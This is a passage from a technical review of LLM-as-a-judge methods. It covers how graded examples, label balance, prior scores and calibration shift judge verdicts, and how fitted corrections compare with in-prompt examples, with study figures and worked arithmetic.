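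Longer prompts made the newer judges stricter. The share of their errors that were wrong passes fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, but mostly because the number of wrong fails tripled, while the number of wrong passes fell by only a quarter. If wrong fails had stayed at 76, the share would have fallen only to 77%. The long prompt produced 231 more fails than the base prompt, of which 81 were correct and 150 were wrong.

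The share of errors that are wrong passes can also stay almost the same when a judge improves. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly passed 74 answers with the base prompt and 61 with the long one, and wrongly failed two with each. Its total errors fell from 76 to 63, but the share that were wrong passes barely changed, from 97.4% to 96.8%.

Some of the fails counted as wrong may be correct. On 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct. They decided the other 47 by hand. On those 47, longer prompts raised the judges' accuracy from 61.8% to 65.0% and then 66.3%. Most of the extra wrong fails came from 124 answers on which the combinations had almost agreed, where the number of wrong fails rose from 14 to 139. Under the long prompt, judges had to fail an answer if its reasoning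 contained a critical error, even when the final result looked plausible. If a judge followed this rule and found a real error that most other judges missed, its verdict counted as wrong.

### Separating examples from instructions

The three prompts differ in more than their examples. The added instructions, principles and procedure could also have made the judges stricter, so the results don't show the effect of the number of examples.

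Instructions and examples can have opposite effects. Raad and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt that didn't list human-rights principles. Adding the principles raised the share of violations that Grok flagged from 75.2% to 79.1%, and then adding the examples lowered it to 76.5%. For Fanar, the principles lowered the share from 31.5% to 25.7%, and the examples then raised it to 45.2%. Adding both at once would have shown almost no change for Grok and a smaller increase for Fanar than the examples produced.

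In 2024, Thakur and colleagues tested two prompts with the same kind of guidelines, one with examples and one without, but they discuss only the overall trend from their shortest prompt to their longest. As prompts got longer, agreement with people rose slightly for the best judges and fell for the others, which may have struggled to follow so many instructions.

To isolate the number of examples, an experiment would have to keep the instructions fixed while k rises through, say, 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Repeating the series with brief and with detailed instructions would show whether good instructions make examples unnecessary. Several other things would need controlling:

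- **Choice and order.** Each value of k needs several random sets of examples in shuffled order. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, had a model grade people's interview answers, which it tended to overrate. On one question, three examples (a low, a medium and a high score) raised weighted kappa from 0.215 to 0.363. Agreement fell with four or five examples, because the model's scores drifted towards that of the last one.
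- **Mix of grades.** The share of passes among the examples should stay the same as k rises, since it can affect strictness by itself.
- **Prompt length.** Some prompts should contain the same example texts without their grades, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, to separate the effect of the grades from that of a longer prompt.
- **Wording.** Half the prompts should ask whether the text passes and half whether it fails. Dong and colleagues found that some models seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred to answer "No".
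- **Human labels.** Several people should grade each test text without seeing the judges' verdicts.

If the judge gives scores instead of only verdicts, researchers can calculate its hit rate and false-alarm rate at every cut-off and plot one against the other. Examples that only change strictness would move the judge along the same curve, while examples that improve its sensitivity would produce more hits at the same false-alarm rate.

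Another set of prompts could use examples graded by someone deliberately stricter than the usual graders. A judge that takes its threshold from the examples should flag more texts, while one whose threshold comes from its training should flag about the same number. The results would help explain why three of the four human-rights judges barely changed.

Such an experiment needs many texts. If a judge flags 80% of 1,000 bad texts and 10% of 1,000 good ones, the difference in d′ between two values of k has a standard error of about 0.1, assuming the two sets of verdicts are independent. Grading the same texts at both values of k would reduce this error somewhat. A shift in threshold as large as Fanar's would be obvious, but a gain in sensitivity as small as Gemini's would be hard to confirm.

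## How the grades shown in the examples pull the judge's own

The human-rights test used four examples, two of aligned answers and two of misaligned ones. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied this mix, known as label balance, to see how it affects a judge's verdicts. Their judge, the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B, graded a video model's answers to questions about short clips. It couldn't see the clips and compared each answer with the correct one, so this was not reference-free grading.

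The researchers took 200 answers from each of two collections: NExT-QA, where the correct answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. Two people graded every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the roughly 15% of cases where they disagreed. By this standard, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were acceptable. The judge then graded the same answers with four different sets of four examples.

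| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | NExT-QA: accepted | NExT-QA: wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | MSVD-QA: wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| Three | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was about 30 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 20 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three "no" examples, it stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. The yes-heavy set seems to have lowered the judge's threshold for accepting an answer without making the judge less sensitive. The judge's d′ with that set on NExT-QA, calculated from these counts, is 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 for the other three sets. Agreement between the judge and people was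 poor with every set. Kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.69 between the two people.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that, within the range they tested, changing the balance of "yes" and "no" examples can inflate a judge's acceptance rate but not deflate it. They suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so "yes" examples add to the lean while "no" examples must first cancel it. Their figures give this explanation limited support. With balanced examples, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. With no examples, it accepted 55% of the full NExT-QA test set and 78% of the MSVD-QA one. Any lean was therefore on MSVD-QA, but the inflation was larger on NExT-QA.

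There was also only one set with each skew. Two of the four questions in the yes-heavy set were about the order of events, compared with one in each of the other sets. The researchers argue that this difference can't explain the jump, because the judge's acceptance rate varied by only about nine points between types of question. But they measured that variation across the questions being graded, so it is only weak evidence of how the questions in the examples affect the judge.

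They also compared sets containing a single example. A "yes" example gave acceptance rates 5 points higher than a "no" example on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA. However, acceptance rates also differed between the two "no" examples, by 6 and 12 points.

The order of the examples may also have had an effect. Each set kept the same order throughout the experiment, but the order could still have differed between sets. If the no-heavy set ended with its one "yes", that last verdict could have offset the three "no" verdicts, as research on older models suggests.

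### Majority and recency effects

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With four examples in the prompt, the model favoured whichever label was more common among them, which they call majority label bias. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, which they call recency bias, and this effect could be stronger. When the prompt showed three positive examples and then one negative, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of sentences negative, although only half were.

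Reordering the same four examples could change the model's accuracy from 54% to 93%. Even with sixteen examples in the prompt, accuracy still varied widely from one set of examples to another. Much of the lost accuracy came from a shifted threshold. For one prompt, requiring a 68% probability before calling a sentence positive, instead of the usual 50%, would have given 94% accuracy.

Newer models may be less susceptible. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, describes a similar four-example test in which larger models and models trained to follow instructions relied less on the majority label. But the effect still appears in *BiasICL* (2025), where models that read medical images diagnosed a condition more often as the share of positive examples rose. The increase was mostly close to linear, unlike the sudden jump in Ahmad and colleagues' judge. This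 difference suggests that their one-directional result may not apply to other models and tasks.

Whether the example grades are correct is a separate question from label balance, which is how often each grade appears, and early results suggested that correctness hardly mattered. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models sixteen examples with randomly assigned labels. Across six models, each used in two ways, this usually lowered performance by no more than five percentage points compared with correct labels. The loss was smaller when the random labels appeared in their true proportions. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones, or the labels with random English words, often did more harm. If the same were true of judges, a developer could worry less about errors in the example grades and more about whether the examples looked like the texts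 to be graded.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), however, re-examined such experiments and found that wrong labels did make a difference in some settings. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that positive sentences were labeled "negative" and vice versa. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it usually gave the reversed answer. Small models mostly kept answering as before.

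Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always lowered the probabilities it assigned to the right answers. This effect grew with the number of examples and tended to be greater in larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used sixteen examples and smaller models, and had measured only the final answers, which are less sensitive to random labels than the probabilities are.

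Even so, a model does not always adopt the rule the examples follow. Kossen and colleagues found that extra examples stopped helping when their labels contradicted what the model had learned in training, and that examples nearer the end of the prompt had more influence. Wei and colleagues found that instruction training made models less likely to follow reversed labels. With every label reversed, Google's PaLM fell to 31% accuracy, while its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to reverse its labels than to take on a persona.

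Most judges are instruction-trained, so a few mistaken grades probably won't override their training about what makes a text good. But these experiments used random or reversed labels. A grade that is one point too generous conflicts much less with that training, so the model may be more likely to follow it.

### Label balance and the number of examples

Small sets of examples are often unbalanced by chance. If 80% of a pool is labelled "yes", the chance that k examples drawn at random all have the same label is 0.8ᵏ + 0.2ᵏ, which is 41% for four examples and about 3% for sixteen. The table also gives the chance that at least three-quarters of the examples are "yes", as in the set that inflated the acceptance rates of Ahmad and colleagues' judge.

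| Examples | Half the pool is "yes": all the same | Half the pool is "yes": at least ¾ "yes" | 80% of the pool is "yes": all the same | 80% of the pool is "yes": at least ¾ "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 31% | 41% | 82% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 87% |

Larger samples match the pool more closely, including any skew towards "yes". With a balanced pool, going from four examples to sixteen therefore nearly eliminates the risk of such a yes-heavy set. With a pool that is 80% "yes", the same increase barely changes that risk, and using 64 examples raises it.

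Many pools of examples are skewed. Ahmad and colleagues point out that people often choose examples to illustrate good answers, or take them from a strong system, so most are graded "yes". A pool of corrections, such as the one LangSmith builds, could contain mostly "no" grades, because if a judge is too lenient, most corrections will change a pass to a fail.

*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) tested models with between 128 and 1,024 examples on a task close to reference-free grading. The model read a question and some steps of reasoning, then judged whether the next step was correct. Between 66% and 95% of the examples were correct steps. Even with at least 128 examples in the prompt, the model rejected only 42 of 104 incorrect steps. A separate predictor given the same examples rejected 93 and accepted 96% of the correct steps, so the examples contained enough information to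 catch most of the errors. The test had no balanced set for comparison, so the skew toward correct steps may not explain all 62 misses.

Sets of examples also differ in ways other than their labels. Ahmad and colleagues drew five sets of one example each and ran the video model and the judge on the full test sets. Across the five sets, the judge accepted 53% to 71% of the video model's answers on NExT-QA and 65% to 79% on MSVD-QA. Such benchmarks report this share as the video model's accuracy.

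One example raised accuracy on NExT-QA by an average of 5.9 points over the five sets, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The gain with the first set was 16 points, so testing only that set would have overstated the average gain.

The video model received the same examples as the judge, so this spread may not come only from the judge. Ahmad and colleagues think that examples with longer answers led the video model to write longer answers, which helped it on NExT-QA and hurt it on MSVD-QA. But they also report that its answers to the 200 questions they checked were identical whatever the examples, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If its answers to the other questions didn't change either, the whole spread came from the judge.

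With four examples in the prompt, four of the five sets gave results within 4.2 points of each other on NExT-QA and 2.1 points on MSVD-QA. With the fifth, yes-heavy set, the judge accepted over 82% of answers on both datasets. Going from one example to four removed most of the ordinary variation between sets but made the worst result much worse.

### Scores as anchors

When the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, a number in the prompt can pull that score up or down, an effect called anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an earlier score for the same text remains in the prompt, which is common when a system repeatedly revises and regrades a text.

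Eight judges scored 20 texts, including summaries, stories, code reviews and answers to factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers told the judges in the prompt that the text was a revision and gave them an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers picked this score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about quality.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average with this information than without it. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. A model's size did not predict how far its scores moved.

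When GPT-4.1 graded one story, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 if the prompt contained a prior score, and it made almost no difference whether that prior score was 1 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of a prior score matters more than its value. But in their test of the same model on a summary, the value also mattered. Raising the prior score by one point raised the new score by 0.27 points.

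Labels can have the same effect. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that another model had misclassified under a company's rules. It corrected 22% of them when the prompt left out the other model's label and 11% when the prompt included it.

The earlier score was for the text being graded, whereas a demonstration's score is for another text. If the earlier grader is assumed to be competent, there is some reason to move towards that grader's score, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the score was random. The prompts also included references to a revision and an attempt number, so the earlier score alone may not account for the whole drop. These results therefore don't show how strongly a demonstration's score would anchor a judge.

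*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), began with an observation closer to that question. While testing a financial assistant, the researchers added one example worth 4 points to the judge's prompt, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. They give no figures for this case. Their experiments instead gave the judge a scored reference answer, which was another answer to the same question labelled with a score from 1 to 5, so they are not reference-free.

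When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, three of the five judges tended to give the answers they graded scores similar to the reference's. A reference scored 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the judges' scores compared with no reference, but led to the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores. A reference with full marks shows what a good answer contains, so many of these changes may be corrections.

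Some of those changes also reflect ordinary instability in the judge's scores. Listing the scale from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark, about half as many as adding the full-mark reference. On the same benchmark, reversing the scale changed more of the small model Qwen3-8B's scores than adding the reference did.

### One scored example

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, which found that averaging gradings helped more than adding graded examples, directly tests the effect of a single scored example from another question. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored four responses to each of about 1,750 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. It succeeded on a question only if it gave the correct response the highest score, with no tie. The example's score came from a single earlier grading by GPT-5.4, so, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, the example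 contained no human grade.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy with one grading | Accuracy with eight gradings averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A correct response ("high") | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| An incorrect response ("low") | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

Of the examples, the incorrect response helped most with one grading, perhaps because it is easier to tell a good response from a clearly bad one. But the gain was only as large as the 95% margin of error on the baseline alone, 2.1 points. A one-sentence instruction about what to look for in each category did slightly better than any of the examples, scoring 74.7% with one grading.

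*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* describes the example as an anchor for the scoring scale, but its measure of success can't show whether anchoring occurred. If the example lowered the scores of all four responses by two points, the same response would still score highest, although fewer responses would reach a fixed pass mark.

### What the remedies cost

Ahmad and colleagues recommend equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples. This takes no extra compute, but may require more human grading. If only 20% of texts fail, people must grade about 40 texts on average to find the eight failures needed for a balanced set of sixteen. A balanced set can also lower agreement when nearly all the texts are good, as stratified examples did for factual consistency in SummEval.

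For a scale with several points, the equivalent is one example for each grade. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models that rated images from 1 to 5 on questions where American and Chinese raters often disagree. The models rarely gave low ratings. On Chinese-themed images, only 12.7% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2.

This share stayed between 10.9% and 12.7%, though it would have risen towards 40% if the models had copied the mix of ratings in the examples. The share of 5s rose by four to seven points. Whether Americans or Chinese people had rated the examples made little difference. The models were rating images, not text, but the result shows that a judge won't necessarily use the full range of grades even when the examples do. If the examples ran in order from 1 to 5, recency could explain the extra 5s, so the test would be worth repeating with the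 examples shuffled.

Shuffling the examples requires no new grading. If the judge sees them in a new order for each text, the last example no longer pulls every verdict in the same direction, but its pull still adds random variation. The overall pass rate may be about right while the verdict on a particular text still depends on which example came last. Averaging each text's grades over several orders reduces this variation but multiplies the number of calls.

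Drawing several sets of examples also shows how much the choice of examples matters, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four draws. With one example, their results on NExT-QA had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between draws, so they would have needed about 46 draws to estimate the average with a standard error of one point. With four examples, leaving out the yes-heavy set, the standard deviation was 2.0 points, and four draws would have been enough. Needing fewer runs can therefore make up for the extra computation that longer prompts require.

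Grading with different draws of examples costs more than grading repeatedly with one prompt. In the test with a single scored example, eight gradings cost five times as much as one, because the developer paid for the prompt once and for eight replies. Eight prompts with different examples would cost eight times as much. A developer could avoid most of this expense by testing several draws on a sample of texts with human grades and, if the results hardly differ, using a single draw for the rest.

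Adding a warning to the prompt takes even less work, but its effect is unpredictable. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and labels. A wrong label then no longer lowered its accuracy when it checked messages that the original model had classified correctly, but a prior score still lowered its grade for a summary by about as much as before. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop in the summary grade from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving out earlier scores that the judge doesn't need is more reliable and shortens the prompt.

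## Confidence as examples are added, and correcting scores afterwards

Balancing the examples, shuffling them and adding warnings all change the prompt. A developer can also keep the prompt the same and adjust the judge's output, either by using values the model computes beyond the score it writes, or by correcting that score with human grades.

### Scores that bunch together

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how judges use a scale when nobody corrects them. They sampled 5,000 prompts from a public collection in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve judges, three of them trained for grading, scored each response ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score for a response 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so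 40% to 50% of the time.

The scores also bunched near the top. On the ten-point scale, preferred responses often scored above 8, and Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues think that most responses look strong when the judge sees them alone. Bunched scores can be accurate, since people also gave nearly all SummEval summaries top marks for factual consistency, but they produce many ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50% of pairs, lower in 7%, and tied them in 43%. The ten-point scale cut the ties to 27%. When the two scores differed on that scale, they matched GPT-4's preference about 84% of the time.

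### Scores read from the model's probabilities

Before a judge writes "8", it has assigned a probability to every number it might write. Girrbach and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate a weighted average:

score = Σ n × p(n)

Suppose a judge gives one response a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives another the same scores with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most probable score is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.2 and 7.8. Calculating these averages involves no random draw, so the result is the same every time. If the judge writes only a score, averaging many gradings approaches the same number but takes more model calls. That may partly explain why averaging worked so well in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, where three gradings brought two-thirds of the gain from eight.

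They tried two other methods. In one, they ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. In the other, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred response higher, averaged over ten benchmarks.

| Judge | Written score (1–10) | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
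|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The weighted average gained four to six points for three judges and lost ten for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained for grading, did not follow the changed prompts at all, although the probe showed that its activations contained useful information. Developers therefore have to test the method on each model they use.

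The researchers broke ties between written scores at random, so a judge that was right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on 50% would be 65% accurate. Much of the gain from weighted averages may come from breaking those ties better than chance. On the two benchmarks with human grades, the three strongest judges' weighted averages correlated with those grades no better than their written scores did, and both correlations averaged just under 0.5.

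Girrbach and colleagues point out that anyone can stretch or shift these finer scores without changing their order, which they say effectively solves the bunching. But the developer still needs human grades to find out which score corresponds to a human grade of 3.

### Confidence with zero to eight examples

A model's probabilities also show how confident it is in its answer. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how this confidence changes as examples are added. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. They drew new random examples for each test item, ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results. The tasks were classification and question answering, not judging. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

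| Task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 37% / 0.26 | 83% / 0.04 | 82% / 0.05 | 81% / 0.07 | 82% / 0.05 | 86% / 0.05 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 67% / 0.02 | 74% / 0.05 | 75% / 0.06 | 74% / 0.05 | 75% / 0.05 | 75% / 0.06 |
| The same, with three answers (CB) | 50% / 0.07 | 70% / 0.31 | 79% / 0.22 | 83% / 0.22 | 81% / 0.19 | 80% / 0.18 |
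| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61% / 0.08 | 93% / 0.16 | 94% / 0.14 | 96% / 0.13 | 96% / 0.11 | 96% / 0.08 |
| Strategy QA | 45% / 0.20 | 62% / 0.15 | 65% / 0.17 | 66% / 0.17 | 67% / 0.16 | 67% / 0.15 |
| Commonsense QA | 36% / 0.05 | 59% / 0.23 | 61% / 0.29 | 68% / 0.25 | 64% / 0.28 | 65% / 0.29 |
| World Tree | 53% / 0.11 | 57% / 0.21 | 62% / 0.25 | 68% / 0.19 | 65% / 0.21 | did not fit |
| OpenBook QA | 39% / 0.04 | 56% / 0.23 | 60% / 0.26 | 64% / 0.21 | 65% / 0.21 | 19% error, see below |

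With eight examples on OpenBook QA, the model's accuracy was 66% and its calibration error was 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

Adding one example to the prompt raised accuracy on all eight tasks and raised calibration error on six. As more examples were added, accuracy mostly rose slowly, while calibration error fell on some tasks and stayed high on others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration first gets worse and then better. The film review results fit this pattern well, but on four of the seven tasks with a result for eight examples, calibration error was clearly higher than with none.

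On the news topics, average confidence jumped from 0.21 without an example to 0.82 with one, and reached only 0.87 with eight. One suggested explanation is that the first example shows the model what the task is, though a single example may leave much about the task uncertain. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, fell from 3.92 to 0.65. Entropy over the four possible topics can't exceed 2, so without an example the model was giving much of its probability to words that weren't valid answers. The first example therefore taught it the answer format, which raises confidence whether or not the answer is right.

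The first example probably has a smaller effect on a current judge that has been told to reply with a number from 1 to 5, because the example isn't needed to show the format. However, Zhang and colleagues found that versions of LLaMA tuned for instructions or chat were more accurate but less well calibrated than the original, and most judges have been tuned in one of these ways.

A high calibration error can also come from too little confidence. With one example, the model got 93% of the film reviews right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of its calibration error of 0.16. The rest must come from underconfidence. On Commonsense QA, by contrast, nearly all its answers with four examples had a confidence above 80%, but only 64% were right.

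Calibration also depends on how varied the examples are. On film reviews, the smaller LLaMA-7B had a calibration error of 0.064 with eight different examples and 0.111 with one example repeated eight times. A longer prompt alone did not improve its calibration.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to focus on how examples change a judge's confidence calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes judges as systematically overconfident and uses probes to estimate their uncertainty. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the calibration of 14 models on JudgeBench, a test for judges.

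A developer can also use examples to estimate the judge's confidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a method by Jung and colleagues that collects K preferences from each of N people. The judge compares the same two responses N times, each time with a different person's preferences as examples, and the method combines the N predictions. With five people, confidence is high if all five predictions agree and low if they split three to two. The developer can then use further human labels to choose a confidence level above which the judge rarely disagrees with people.

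### Fitting a correction to the six-text example

Instead of putting human grades in the prompt, a developer can use them to learn how the judge's scores differ from people's. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, studies a correction that is a straight line:

corrected score = α + β × judge's score

Here α moves all the scores up or down, and β stretches or compresses them. Morandi estimates the line with a Bayesian method that also gives a margin of uncertainty, but ordinary least squares shows the idea:

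1. Have people and the judge grade the same texts.
2. For each text, multiply the judge's distance from its own average by the human grade's distance from the human average, and add up the products.
3. Divide this sum by the sum of the judge's squared distances from its average. The result is β.
4. Subtract β times the judge's average from the human average. The result is α.

In the six-text example, people gave 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and judge A gave 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. Each text's distance from the average is the same in both sets of scores, so β = 1 and α = 2.5 − 3.5 = −1. Subtracting one point from each of judge A's scores gives perfect agreement.

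Judge B gave 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. Its line has β = 4.5 / 5.5 = 0.82 and α = 0.45, which changes the scores to 1.3, 2.1, 2.9, 2.1, 2.9 and 3.7. The average squared error falls slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30, but the average absolute error rises from 0.33 to 0.42. Rounding the corrected scores to whole grades gives the original scores again, and the third and fourth texts are still in the wrong order.

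Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, recommend quantile matching, an old method for making the scores of different exams comparable:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human grade with the same share of human grades at or below it. Five of judge A's six scores are 4 or lower, and five of the six human grades are 3 or lower, so a 4 becomes a 3. Judge B already uses each grade as often as people do, so quantile matching doesn't change its scores. It also wouldn't change the scores of a judge that assigned grades at random but used each one as often as people do.

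### Why a correction can't repair a wrong ranking

Neither method can put judge B's texts in the right order. When β is positive, a higher score stays higher after the correction. Quantile matching may merge two scores into one but never swaps them. Judge B gave a 2 to both the second and the fourth text, which people graded 2 and 3, so a correction that uses only the score will give both texts the same corrected score.

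Subasic and colleagues compared 17 corrections on four judges and five sets of graded texts. Quantile matching reduced the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. But across all the corrections, the median Spearman correlation with human grades was 0.494 both before and after correction.

Examples act before the judge chooses a score, so they can change the ranking. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, four examples raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human scores on SummEval. Neither of these corrections could have done that on a judge with a positive β, except by merging scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models as judges of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Examples almost doubled the spread of the models' scores, from 32% to 62% of the human spread, but raised their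 average correlation with human scores only from 0.08 to 0.12, so the scores were still a poor guide to which answers people preferred.

Examples can also make a ranking worse, as stratified examples did for factual consistency in SummEval. A developer can check β before choosing between examples and a correction. Morandi suggests that if β is probably below about 0.3, the judge's scores hardly follow people's scores, and the developer should examine the prompt instead of correcting the scores.

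A correction can change the ranking if it uses information besides the score. For instance, it could add points for a feature of the text that counts for more in people's scores than in the judge's. But it then needs enough labels to estimate the effect of each feature.

### The same labels in the prompt or in a correction

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared the two uses of human labels directly. Their correction, Bridge, starts from the probability that the judge gives to each grade. For some judges they read these probabilities from the model, and for others they estimated them from 50 gradings. Bridge condenses the probabilities into one number z, which is high when the judge favours high grades. It then uses the human labels to fit this formula:

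P(human grade is k or lower) = σ(cₖ − z/β)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. On a five-point scale, Bridge learns only five numbers from the labels, which are the four cut-offs cₖ and β. It can learn, for example, that people often give a 3 where the judge is almost certain of a 4. Bridge then produces a probability for each human grade, which can improve both the grades and the confidence in them.

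The researchers tested Bridge on six judges with 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 labels, drawing the labels ten times. One set of texts had human grades from 1 to 5, and the other had human preferences between two chatbot responses. On both sets, Bridge's predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the uncorrected judges.

In an appendix, they put the same labelled texts in the prompt of one judge, GPT-4o-mini, using up to 80 examples. The examples improved its results slightly, but much less than Bridge's correction did. This is the closest available comparison of the two methods for a fixed number of labels, but it covers only one small model and a single random split of the data, because long prompts were expensive. The measures also suit Bridge, which is fitted to predict the probabilities of human grades, while a judge with examples in its prompt only continues a text.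 The examples might have done better on a test of how well each method ranks the responses.

A developer can both add examples and correct the scores, but the order matters. New examples change the judge's scores, so a correction fitted to the old prompt may no longer suit them. In Zhang and colleagues' results on confidence, LLaMA-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.223 on film reviews with one example in the prompt. A correction fitted to its answers without examples reduced this to 0.062, and one fitted to its answers with one example reduced it to 0.007. The labels used for the correction should also come from texts outside the prompt, because the judge could copy the grades of texts in it.

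Putting 80 examples in the prompt also costs more to run than a fitted correction. The judge has to process the examples again for every text it grades, at full price unless the provider discounts repeated prompts, while the correction takes a few arithmetic operations.

### How many labels a correction needs

Correcting a constant error takes few labels. If the gap between the judge's score and the human grade has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across texts, the average gap has a standard error of 0.15 points with 30 labels and 0.08 with 100.

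Morandi finds that a straight-line correction stops improving after about 30 to 50 labels. With 100 labels, it brought a judge that scored 0.71 points too high to within 0.08 points of the correct average, and using 1,500 labels helped little more. With 1,500 labels, a neural network that can fit curves had an average error of 0.32 points, compared with 0.36 for the line. But Morandi simulated the judge and used GPT-4's scores in place of human grades. The simulation included a curve in the judge's errors that no straight line can fit, so the network's advantage may be smaller with real judges.

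Subasic and colleagues used real judges and human grades and reached a similar conclusion. Using 100 labels typically gave results about 2% worse than using every available label, and 200 labels did about as well as all of them. Corrections worked worst on BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own grading guide but the same correction is applied to every task. Maia Polo and colleagues, however, saw their clearest advantage over a simpler correction on that benchmark. Both findings can hold because Subasic and colleagues compared the error remaining on each dataset with the average over all five, and a correction can help a lot on a difficult dataset but still leave a large error.

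More complicated corrections need more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) combined the outputs of up to seven judges. One approach estimates a separate human grade for every combination of outputs. Seven judges using five grades each can produce 78,125 combinations, most of which will never appear among a few hundred labelled texts. Simpler formulas had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons on real data, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

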